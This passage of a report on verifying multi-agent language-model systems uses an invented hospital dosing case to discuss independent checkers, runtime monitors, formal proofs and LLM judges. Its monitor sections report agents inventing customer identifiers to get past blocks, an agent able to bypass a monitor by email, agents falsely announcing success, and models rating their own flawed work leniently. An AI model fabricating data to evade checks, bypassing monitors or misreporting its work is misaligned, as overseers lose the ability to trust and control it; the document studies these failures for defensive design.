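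That limit is an average over all the programs that comparable teams might have written. Suppose 100 hospitals each commission such a program. In about 95 of them, no wrong doses would get through. In the other five, up to 5 per cent of orders could be wrong, because the theorem assumes that a flawed program gives no protection. The average across all 100 hospitals is at most 0.25 per cent, but any one hospital's rate may differ from that average.

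The theorem does not help if the checker is another language model. Nobody can plausibly claim that a language model will never fail, so q is practically 1 and the limit is p. A second model may still catch many errors, but estimating its value requires measuring how often the two models fail together. The theorem also covers only the failures that the checker is designed to catch.

### Doubt about the two probabilities

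In practice, an assessor has to estimate p and q, and doubts about them may be linked. Suppose the hospital's assessor thinks the project was equally likely to have been careful, with p and q both 0.1 per cent, or careless, with both 1.9 per cent. The average of each is 1 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives one failure in 10,000. But averaging the two possible products gives 1.81 in 10,000, nearly twice as high.

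Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only plausible reason for such a link is a cause common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They allow for it with a third number, C, the assessor's probability that there is a shared fault. They again assume the worst, that such a fault makes both channels fail every time:

- probability of system failure ≤ C + (1 − C) × p × q

Here p and q are the assessor's estimates for the case with no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a C of about one in 100,000, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for common-cause faults. The table shows the effect.

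| p and q, each | p × q | Limit with C = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1.1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1.0 in 100,000 |

Once both channels are good, improving them further makes almost no difference, because most of the remaining failures come from faults they share. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a short restatement of the theorem, adds that the channels might also share the communications that coordinate them.

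A hospital would probably have more shared causes of failure than a reactor. If a nurse enters 154 kilograms for a patient who weighs 154 pounds, the agents and the program will agree on the wrong dose. If one record in 1,000 has such an error, about one order in 1,000 will be wrong. That is ten times the limit calculated above for agents and a program with values of one in 100.

Estimating q also depends partly on judgement. For a program that engineers have formally proved correct, Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could justify a q of about one in 1,000. Most of that allowance covers mistakes in translating the requirements into mathematics, and gaps between the mathematical model and the program that runs. Only about a tenth covers errors in the proof software. When other researchers first used software to analyse a set of handwritten formal specifications, they found flaws in most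 of them. Testing can support the estimate, but a single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developer then has to replace the whole channel.

### Needless alarms

A checker can also block orders that are right. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate type of failure with its own rate and consequences, because the theorem limits only how often wrong orders get through. This failure can arise on more orders, since most orders are right.

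Suppose the hospital's checker catches every wrong order but also blocks 1 per cent of the correct ones. If the agents get 2 per cent of the 200 daily orders wrong, the checker will block about four wrong orders and two correct ones a day. If better agents get only 0.1 per cent wrong, it will block about one wrong order every five days and still block about two correct ones a day. About ten of every eleven blocked orders would then be correct, and staff might start to override the checker.

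How disruptive each alarm is depends on what happens next. The theorem applies to systems that can stop safely, but urgent drug orders cannot wait, so the hospital would need a pharmacist or doctor available to handle blocked orders quickly.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants reduce emergency shutdowns by using an intermediate system that steps in early to keep the reactor within safe limits. This system needs less assurance than the shutdown system, because the final guarantee of safety does not depend on it. In the hospital, a second language model could do this job by returning doubtful doses to the agents before the doses reach the program. It could fail without weakening the program's protection, as long as every order still went through the program.

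### One check or several?

If the hospital accepts that it needs independent checks, it still has to decide where to put them. Suppose each of its four agents introduces an error into 2 per cent of orders, and a checker catches 95 per cent of errors wherever it is placed. Suppose also that the hospital corrects every error the checker catches, and that each error goes through only one check.

| | Check after each agent | Check only the final order |
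|---|---|---|
| Errors before checking | 2% at each stage | 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8% |
| Errors that escape | 4 × 2% × 5% = 0.4% | 7.8% × 5% = 0.4% |
| Checks per order | 4 | 1 |
| Right orders needlessly stopped, at 1% per check | 3.9% | 1% |

Checking every agent lets through practically the same number of wrong orders as checking only the result, but it takes four times as many checks and causes nearly four times as many false alarms. Checking every agent therefore needs a separate justification.

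Checking each agent's output also cannot replace the final check. If two agents interpret a daily amount differently, as in the earlier example, each output may pass its own check. Only a check of the whole order against the patient's needs would find the problem.

### Errors are easier to see at their source

The calculation above assumes that a checker is equally good at every stage. Singh and Pawar (2026) tested this assumption in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using a chain of four agents that analysed company accounts. They planted 346 false figures in the first agent's output, changing amounts by 15 to 40 per cent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then looked for suspicious claims at each stage without seeing the source documents, and a conventional program compared the figures with the correct ones.

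| Output checked | Errors GPT-4o found | Errors the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher (first agent) | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer (last agent) | 50.9% | 67.1% |

The biggest drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into growth rates and ratios. A checker can find an error in a company's reported costs by comparing them directly with its accounts, but to find the same error in "an 8.3 per cent increase", it has to reverse the calculation.

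Suppose the hospital's checker catches 95 per cent of errors at their source but loses accuracy further down the chain at the same rate as Singh and Pawar's program. About 0.4 per cent of all orders would still get through with errors if each stage were checked, because each error would be checked for at its source. With only a final check, the figure would be about 1.9 per cent. That difference is substantial, but the hospital's final output is easier to check than a financial report. A program that calculates 350 milligrams from the original record will reject 770 milligrams, however many agents have handled the order.

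Singh and Pawar report a much larger benefit. In a separate experiment, 16.2 per cent of the false figures survived when a program checked every handover, compared with 58.4 per cent when it checked only the final output and 60.7 per cent with no checks. But the comparison is unfair because the final check could only detect errors, while the checks between agents could also send corrections to the next agent. A fair test would let the final check return a report for revision.

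The same experiment suggests that more checks may not always help. The check after the first agent caught 75.4 per cent of the false figures, and all three checks together caught 76.9 per cent. Given their individual rates, the three checks would have caught about 89 per cent if they had missed errors independently. The checks used the same method, so they tended to miss the same errors.

Catching an error was also easier than correcting it. In 87 of the 266 cases where a check caught a false figure, the next agent left the figure out but did not replace it with the right one. A hospital would have to block any order with a missing dose.

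### Actions before the end

A final check comes too late if an agent has already done something nobody can undo. Suppose the hospital's treatment agent tells nurses to stop a patient's current drug while the other agents prepare the new order. A check of the finished order might reject it, but the patient would already have missed a dose.

Singh and Pawar recommend a check before any agent writes to a shared memory, because every agent that later reads the memory will receive any error it contains. In the hospital, an unchecked summary in the patient's record could affect orders for months.

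This is probably the best reason to check before the end of the chain in safety-critical work, but it supports a check before each consequential action, not necessarily after every agent. If the hospital's first three agents only write messages and only the order agent can act, one check before the order is sent is enough for this purpose.

### The cost of repeating a long chain

When a final check rejects an order, the agents have to start again. This adds little work in a chain of four, because about 92 per cent of orders are right the first time. But in a chain of 1,000 steps with the same 2 per cent error rate, the chance that every step is right is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion, so a final check would reject almost every attempt.

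With a check after each step, the agents would repeat only the rejected steps, about 20 in all. But the checks would have to be very good. If they missed 5 per cent of errors, only about 36 per cent of the finished chains would be error-free.

Real chains don't follow this arithmetic exactly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and one error can make the next more likely. It cites a study of 2,518 runs in which agents rarely caught their own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. If early errors do lead to more errors, early checks are more valuable than the arithmetic suggests.

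The best interval between checks depends on what a check costs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) adapts a formula that engineers use to decide how often a long computation should save its work. If a check costs c times as much as a step and each step fails with probability ε, the cheapest interval is roughly:

- steps between checks = √(c / ε)

With a 2 per cent error rate and a check that takes half as much computation as a step, the formula gives a check every √25, or five, steps. If the computation a check takes is proportional to the number of steps it covers, checking every step uses the least computation overall. The formula minimises computation and does not account for harm to a patient, so a safety-critical system may need more frequent checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) makes a similar calculation for people, allowing for the time a user spends confirming the work, finding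 the first wrong step and correcting it.

Checking an agent's work at regular intervals may not be the best choice. *LEAD* (2026) finds that errors on long puzzles concentrate on a few hard steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks every few steps with checks triggered by events in the agent's work. The regular checks cost substantially more on both of its benchmarks and were notably less accurate on one.

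Checks at several levels can also show which part of the work to repeat. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, propose separate checkers for the individual steps, the plan and the final answer. The agent repeats a rejected step but returns to planning if the plan is faulty. In a small pilot, a configuration with checks answered eight of ten questions and declined the other two, while two configurations without checks answered none. The pilot left out the plan checker. It also changed how the agent's loop handled repeated actions and unreadable output, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checks.

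### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated error correction at every step of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier work, leading models that attempted the whole puzzle alone usually succeeded only with up to five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves.

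The researchers gave each agent a single move to make. All the agents used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model. Each move went as follows:

1. The agent receives the overall strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move.
2. It returns the next move and the new positions.
3. The software discards the answer if it is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.
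4. The software collects more answers until one has three more votes than any other.
5. The winning positions go to the next agent.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the samples are independent. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right answer wins is:

- pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, so the whole run would probably contain an error. A lead of three would leave about one in a billion. The method depends on small steps because an agent that had to make 1,000 moves would get them all right only 37 per cent of the time, and two wrong answers could differ anywhere in the sequence.

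The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, but the agents were not fully independent. Before the software discarded suspect answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected by chance. Discarding badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors. Very long answers were also suspect, with about one in ten wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

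The result is strong evidence that correcting errors at every step can make a very long chain reliable. It is weaker evidence for independent checking, because the voters were copies of one model. Voting worked because most of their errors were random rather than shared.

The puzzle is also much easier to divide and check than most safety-critical work. The researchers already knew how to split it into steps, and they gave every agent a correct strategy. Each position has only one right next move, so the software could compare answers exactly. A short list of disk positions contains everything the next agent needs, whereas a summary of a patient's record inevitably leaves things out. The steps are about equally hard. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that some important problems may be hard to divide this way, and that a single step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long task.

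In the hospital, for example, a confusing record might lead the model to the same wrong weight 60 per cent of the time. Voting until one answer leads by three votes would then select the right weight only about 23 per cent of the time. More votes from the same model would make the wrong weight even more likely to win, but a program that reads the weight and its unit from the original record could correct the error.

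## What can rules, proofs and runtime monitors check?

Conventional software can check any requirement that someone has stated exactly, provided the software can observe whether the output meets it. A program can confirm that a dose fits a patient's recorded weight, or that a drone is inside its permitted airspace, without relying on a language model. A program cannot check whether an antibiotic suits a patient unless someone has defined "suits" precisely. AI is making it much easier to prove that software meets a formal specification, but writing the right specification is still difficult.

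| Check | What it guarantees | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range | The output has the right fields, with values inside set limits | A list of fields and limits | The value is plausible but wrong |
| Recalculation | The output matches a trusted program's answer | A formula and trustworthy inputs | The formula or an input is wrong |
| Rule over a sequence of actions | No action that the monitor watches breaks the rule | A precise rule and control of every route to the action | The rule leaves out a danger, or the agent finds another route |
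| Output with its own proof | The output meets a formal specification | A specification and a small program that checks proofs | The specification differs from what people want |
| Monitor with a backup controller | The system stays within a set of safe states | Reliable sensors, and a backup that can always take over in time | A sensor misleads the monitor, or no safe backup exists |

### Limits and recalculation

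The invented hospital could require every order to contain a drug, a dose and a unit, and reject any dose of its antibiotic above 500 milligrams. That limit would stop the 770-milligram order. But if the agents made the same mistake for a patient who weighs 99 pounds (45 kilograms), they would order 495 milligrams instead of 225, and the order would pass. Lowering the limit to 400 milligrams would stop this order but would also stop a correct order of 450 milligrams for a 90-kilogram patient.

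A program that recalculates each dose from the original record avoids this trade-off, but it needs the right weight and an up-to-date formula. If doctors lowered the dose for older patients to 4 milligrams per kilogram and nobody updated the program, it would block correct orders and approve excessive ones.

Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. A program can confirm that a staff rota never leaves a ward unstaffed, even if it could not have written the rota. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using analysis tools or simulators to check plans, schedules, software and physical designs, because the check doesn't depend on how the AI produced them. They warn that a tool may be unable to analyse a very original design. For example, an aerodynamic simulator might not work for an aeroplane with different left and right sides.

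### A rule about a sequence of actions

A check on a single output can miss a danger that depends on the order of events. A dose may be correct when a program confirms it but wrong an hour later, after a nurse corrects the patient's weight. The hospital could prevent this with the following rule:

- In plain words: an order may go to the pharmacy only if the program has confirmed its dose and the patient's record has not changed since.
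- In formal notation: □(send → (¬change S confirm))

The notation is *temporal logic*, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. The box means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". "A S B" means that B has happened and A has held ever since. "Confirm" occurs when the program recalculates the dose from the original record and gets the same figure as the order.

A runtime monitor can enforce this rule by storing one yes-or-no value for each order. The value starts at "no", becomes "yes" when the program confirms the dose, and returns to "no" if the record changes. The monitor lets the order agent send the order only if the value is "yes". The table shows four orders for a patient whose recorded weight is 154 pounds (70 kilograms).

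| Events | Value at sending | Result | Safe order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order for 350 mg → program confirms → send | Yes | Sent | Yes |
| Order for 770 mg → program calculates 350 mg → send | No | Blocked | No |
| Order for 350 mg → program confirms → nurse corrects weight to 50 kg → send | No | Blocked | No |
| Order for 350 mg → program confirms → send, but the patient is allergic to the drug | Yes | Sent | No |

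The last order could kill the patient but still follows the rule, because the rule does not mention allergies. The hospital could add a rule that blocks any drug on the patient's allergy list. That rule would still miss an allergy recorded only in a nurse's note, such as "came out in a rash last time".

The monitor must also control every route to the pharmacy. If the order agent has access to email, it could send the pharmacist an order that never passes through the monitor.

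### How well do monitors work?

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. They consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules. The table gives the results they report for three systems.

| System | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Checks each action against written rules | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling robots |
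| Agent-C | Prevents the model from generating a tool call that would break a rule about the order of actions | Raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| ProbGuard | Estimates the chance that the agent will break a rule later | Warned of violations in autonomous driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37% |

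Agent-C's compliance rate of 100 per cent covers only the rules in the test, not dangers that nobody wrote a rule for. Agent-C also raised GPT-5's task completion score from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent, because it has the model generate a permitted action instead of a forbidden one.

ProbGuard uses records of past runs to estimate how often an agent moves from each state to the next. Suppose that when a weight is missing, the hospital's dose agent asks for it 80 per cent of the time and guesses 20 per cent of the time. If half of its guesses produce a wrong dose, a missing weight carries a 10 per cent chance of a wrong dose, and a monitor could warn staff before the agent has done anything wrong. The hospital would have to collect new records whenever it replaced the model.

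Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In one study of customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of the actions that broke a rule, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. They often invented customer identifiers to get past a block, then invented more when those were blocked too. The study calls this the "verifier tax". It tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and stronger models might complete more tasks within the rules.

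A hospital agent that must enter a patient's weight to send an order might similarly make one up. Dantas and colleagues propose checking every identifier an agent supplies against a trusted list. None of the systems they reviewed fully does this. The hospital could extend this check to weights and other values by comparing them with the original record.

The survey found little work on groups of agents. One system, AgentProof, can check a fixed workflow before it runs, but it cannot do this for agents that choose their next steps as they go. Of the 18 workflows it checked, 55 per cent failed a rule about human approval. The two studies of groups in the survey modelled the whole group as one machine, which could hide failures that depend on the timing of separate agents.

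### Translating words into formal rules

Safety requirements are usually written in ordinary language and must be translated before a monitor can enforce them. Language models are good at producing rules in the correct form, but much worse at preserving the meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its translations were valid in form 96.1 per cent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 per cent of the time. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent. Translations into temporal logic were correct more often, between 44.4 and 86.1 per cent of the time, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities.

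Mistranslations can be hard to spot. A model might translate the hospital's rule as □(send → ◇confirm), where ◇ means "now or at a later moment". The formula is valid, but it allows the order agent to send 770 milligrams first and have the program check the dose afterwards. A monitor enforcing it would report no violation while the patient received the wrong dose.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may translate more accurately, but a hospital would still need people to review the rules and try them on examples. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes using language models to draft rules and predict what a system will do next, while still using formal methods to build the monitor and enforce its rules. The monitor can ignore an unreliable prediction and rely on what it has observed.

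Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence in their survey is weak. They gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. These seven include the accuracy of translation into the planning language, the 100 per cent compliance rates, ProbGuard's early warnings and the verifier tax. One person selected the 38 studies. Three people later screened the results of a repeated search and agreed that 11 relevant studies were missing and that three of the 38 did not belong.

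### Outputs that carry their own proof

An agent can supply evidence that makes its output easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with a single multiplication. For software, the evidence can be a formal proof. The agent writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a *proof checker* confirms that every step follows from fixed rules.

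Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it does not matter if the model sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the agent try again. The checker is a small program that engineers can verify. If proofs took less work to produce, it would also be easier to use Littlewood and Rushby's theorem, which requires a checker that is probably free of faults.

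Proofs about software used to take experts years, but this is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes another project, in which Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been collaborating on one since 2024.

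The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such testing can find crashes but cannot rule them out, whereas a proof covers every input within its scope. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the project's test programs, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They show that, in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, each program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

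These guarantees are valuable, but they do not show that a library gives the right answers. A library that calculated drug doses could meet the same specification and still return 770 milligrams for every patient. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specification and modelling. People still have to decide whether the proved statement is the one they need, even if they don't have to read 180 million lines of proof.

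### Proving the wrong thing

A verifier can accept a program that has no useful specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use another group's method to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple problems, the verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. But 94.7 per cent of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the verifier had confirmed only basic properties, such as that the program would finish. Only 1.9 per cent referred to a condition defined in a separate specification.

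This means that a set of programs can be "99 per cent verified" without anyone having proved that the programs do their job. It does not show that the model cannot write specifications, because the worked example in its instructions had no such statement either. The 98 per cent of programs may still be correct, and a program can state its requirement without referring to a separate specification.

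Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires every program to refer to a condition in its specification. On two other sets of problems, 11.5 and 14.8 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. Faulty tests or software tools could explain some failures, but the most likely reason is that the specifications did not capture the task. For example, suppose a program should return the largest of several numbers, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 would have a valid proof, even though it gives the wrong answer for 5, 3 and 7.

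Running the specification on deliberately wrong answers can reveal such gaps. If it accepts them, it is too weak. The hospital could test its rules on past dangerous orders, including orders for patients with allergies.

Many judgements have no specification to check them against. A proof that the treatment agent chose the right antibiotic would need a formal definition of "right" that accounts for the infection, the patient's other illnesses and drugs, and the patient's wishes. If the hospital formalised its prescribing guideline, a program could prove that a choice follows the guideline, but not that the guideline suits this patient. A proof about the software that runs the agent would not help either, because that software can work perfectly while the model makes a bad choice.

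### Checking which model produced an output

A different kind of check confirms where an output came from. Suppose the hospital has tested its agents with one model, but a supplier secretly switches to a cheaper one. The hospital's test results would no longer apply, even if the new outputs looked normal.

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, propose detecting such a switch by having the stated model repeat part of its work. A model that chooses its words at random will still make the same choices if the settings, the starting value of the random-number generator, the software and the hardware are all identical. The check has three steps:

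1. A validator gives its own copy of the model the original request and the first part of the answer.
2. The copy generates the next part.
3. The validator compares this with the original answer, word for word.

In a test with the model Llama 3, generating an answer of 792 tokens took 32.13 seconds, while checking its last 50 tokens took 2.59 seconds, about 12 times less. The saving comes from checking only a sixteenth of the answer. If someone has changed only a few words elsewhere, the validator will miss them, so Chong and colleagues have several validators each check random segments. If an answer has k segments, f of which someone has altered, and each of q validators checks one, the chance of detection is:

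- 1 − ((k − f) / k)^q

If an answer has 20 segments and two have been altered, ten validators that each check one segment at random would detect the change 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If each checked two segments, they would detect it over 88 per cent of the time. But together they would then regenerate as much text as the whole answer contains, and one trusted validator that regenerated all of it would be certain to find the change. The random method is therefore useful mainly for sharing the work among validators when no single one is trusted to do it all.

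The method failed when the validator used a different type of graphics processor, because small rounding differences changed the output. A hospital would need identical hardware and a copy of the language model, which it usually cannot get if the model runs on its maker's servers. More importantly, replay does not check whether an answer is true. If the right model misread 154 pounds as 154 kilograms, an exact replay would repeat the mistake and confirm that the output came from that model.

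### Handing over to a simple backup

A system that has to keep moving needs a safe action to replace a blocked one. A drone that receives no commands, for example, may drift or fall. In the *Simplex* arrangement, a monitor watches a complex controller, such as an agent, and hands control to a simple, well-tested backup when the system is close to becoming unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must stay inside a *geofence*, a permitted volume of airspace. Conventional navigation software tracks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the geofence.

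The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the violation. For a drone flying straight towards the boundary, it can leave the agent in control only as long as:

- distance to the boundary > v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the drone's speed, t is the longest delay before the backup takes effect, and a is the rate at which the backup can slow the drone. At 10 metres a second, with a delay of half a second and braking of 2.5 metres per second squared, the backup needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres to stop the drone. At 20 metres a second, it needs 10 + 80 = 90 metres. If the monitor triggered the backup only when the drone reached the boundary, the drone would always cross it.

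The drone will stay inside the fence whatever commands the agent gives. That is a stronger guarantee than a rule that merely blocks actions, but it depends on the position sensor and the assumed braking rate. A strong tailwind could make the drone stop more slowly than the formula predicts. The guarantee also covers only the fence, so the drone could still hit someone inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby add that monitors and backups make a system more complex and can introduce new failures.

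The hospital has no equally simple backup. For an urgent infection, it could give a standard first dose that its doctors had approved in advance, while a doctor reviewed the case. But a patient allergic to the standard drug would need something else.

### Monitors that have to perceive the world

The geofence is easy to check because the monitor can get the drone's position without machine learning. A self-driving car is harder to check, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede, because its monitor usually needs machine learning to locate pedestrians.

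They illustrate the difficulty with the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's sensors first detected the victim, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept changing how it classified the victim, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to "unknown", and never correctly predicted the victim's path. A monitor that relied on the same software would have had no correct prediction of that path to compare with the car's.

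A simpler monitor could use conventional software to detect obstacles ahead and brake. This would cover only some dangers, since one American study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. The monitor might also brake needlessly, so the main system would have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brakes. A second perception system with different sensors and training could catch more dangers, but nobody can show that it would fail independently of the first.

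Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest layers like those in a nuclear plant, with a conventional backup behind a monitor that uses AI. The car could also have several simple backups for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking in heavy traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on motorways. Another piece of conventional software would choose among them.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a driverless shuttle bus on its own track does not need sophisticated perception. The hospital could similarly require staff to enter weights, allergies and kidney function in fixed fields, which a simple program can read. Staff would have more to enter and could still make mistakes, and much of what matters would remain in the notes, where only a language model or a person could check it.

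## How well do language models and people check an agent's work?

Language models catch many of an agent's mistakes, but they also accept some bad work and reject some good work. In recent tests, the best models were right about nine times in ten when judging whether an agent had completed an everyday task on a phone. They do much worse when an agent wrongly reports success, and they tend to be lenient towards mistakes they would make themselves. People also accept some bad work and reject some good work, and they cannot read as much as models can.

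### When is checking easier than producing?

A second model is most useful where nobody can write a rule to check the agent's work, as with the choice of an antibiotic. A language model can at least assess that choice using the patient's notes.

Checking is easier than doing the original job for some tasks, as designers hope, but not for all. Anyone can check a solution to an equation by substituting it back in, and running a program's tests shows whether it passes them. But to check whether a scan shows pneumonia, the checker has to read the scan, which repeats the original work. A forecast is even harder to check because the evidence that would settle it does not exist yet.

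In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers to nine sets of problems. Checking improved the results most consistently on mathematics and logic. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had each of six small models answer questions about medical images, then judge its own answers in a new conversation. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers, and about half of all their verdicts were mistaken. Larger models may do better, but they would still have to read the image again.

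### Missed errors and false alarms

A checker can accept a bad output, which is a *missed error*, or reject a good one, which is a *false alarm*. Each has its own rate:

- missed-error rate m = bad outputs accepted / all bad outputs
- false-alarm rate f = good outputs rejected / all good outputs

Research papers often use the term "false positive", which can mean either a missed error or a false alarm. Lu and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a missed error. In papers where the positive verdict is "fault found", a false positive is a false alarm.

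A checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and it can have a low rate of one error and a high rate of the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of published results, cites a model that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2 per cent of right ones. On different tests, another model accepted only 2.0 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 per cent of right ones.

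As the earlier example of the dose checker showed, false alarms can outnumber catches when errors are rare. If a share p of outputs is bad:

- good outputs rejected for each bad one caught = f(1 − p) / ((1 − m)p)

Suppose the invented hospital's checker misses 10 per cent of wrong orders and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 orders, or 50 days' work.

| Orders that are wrong | Wrong orders caught | Wrong orders missed | Right orders rejected | Right orders rejected for each wrong one caught |
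|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 180 | 20 | 980 | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | 111 |

The checker's verdicts are 90 per cent accurate in every row. In the last row, a program that accepted everything would be 99.9 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to a checker's value. The hospital would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent to get down to one false alarm per catch in that row. By the 3/n rule, it would have to test about 3,300 correct orders without a false alarm to demonstrate that rate.

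Published tests are usually much smaller. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a checker that raised no false alarms on 100 faultless runs of a customer-service agent. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. At that rate, if 5 per cent of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its alarms would be false.

### How accurate are recent models?

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 recorded runs of agents operating phones, and people labelled each run as a success or a failure. The researchers then tested six checking methods with five models. Gemini 3 Flash reached 90.9 per cent accuracy and GPT-5-mini 90.8 per cent, both with a simple method that showed the model up to 48 screenshots. More elaborate methods did not consistently do better. On the hardest cases, one model mostly rejected good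 runs while another mostly accepted bad ones, so a hospital choosing between them would need to know how often each model makes each kind of error.

Results on web agents are similar. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) measures how well models separate successful runs from failed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 scored about 0.92 and a version of Claude Opus about 0.93. A score of 0.92 means the model would rate a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one about 92 per cent of the time.

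Unintended side effects were much harder to find. Models built specially for such decisions scored between 6.5 and 35.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. A checker with this weakness might confirm that an agent placed the right drug order but overlook that it also cancelled another one.

Language models also have trouble detecting when an agent wrongly reports success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that announces a refund of $686 when the database has no record of one. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, tried to tell such runs from real successes, and none scored above 0.65 on the same scale, even with the full task specification. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier that Advani trained on word patterns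 in labelled runs reached 0.83.

The gap between 0.65 and 0.92 probably has two causes. Advani's checkers were older, and the test left out failures that the agents had admitted, which are easy to catch. A safety-critical system needs its checker mainly for the failures that agents don't admit.

### A fresh conversation

When a language model checks an agent's work, designers can make the check more independent by using a new conversation, a different model, different evidence or different tools. Starting a new conversation is the easiest of these changes.

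In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated code and agents' actions. They rated the same work either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new one. In new conversations, their ratings separated correct from incorrect code almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. The score fell to 0.89 when a model rated its code in the response that produced it, and to 0.92 when it did so in its next turn. The change was mainly that the models gave higher ratings to incorrect code.

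In extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 in the original one. Telling a model that it had written the work did not by itself produce the bias, and more reasoning did not consistently remove it. The bias was much weaker when models rated work by others, so a developer who tests a self-checking agent on such work will overestimate how well the agent checks its own.

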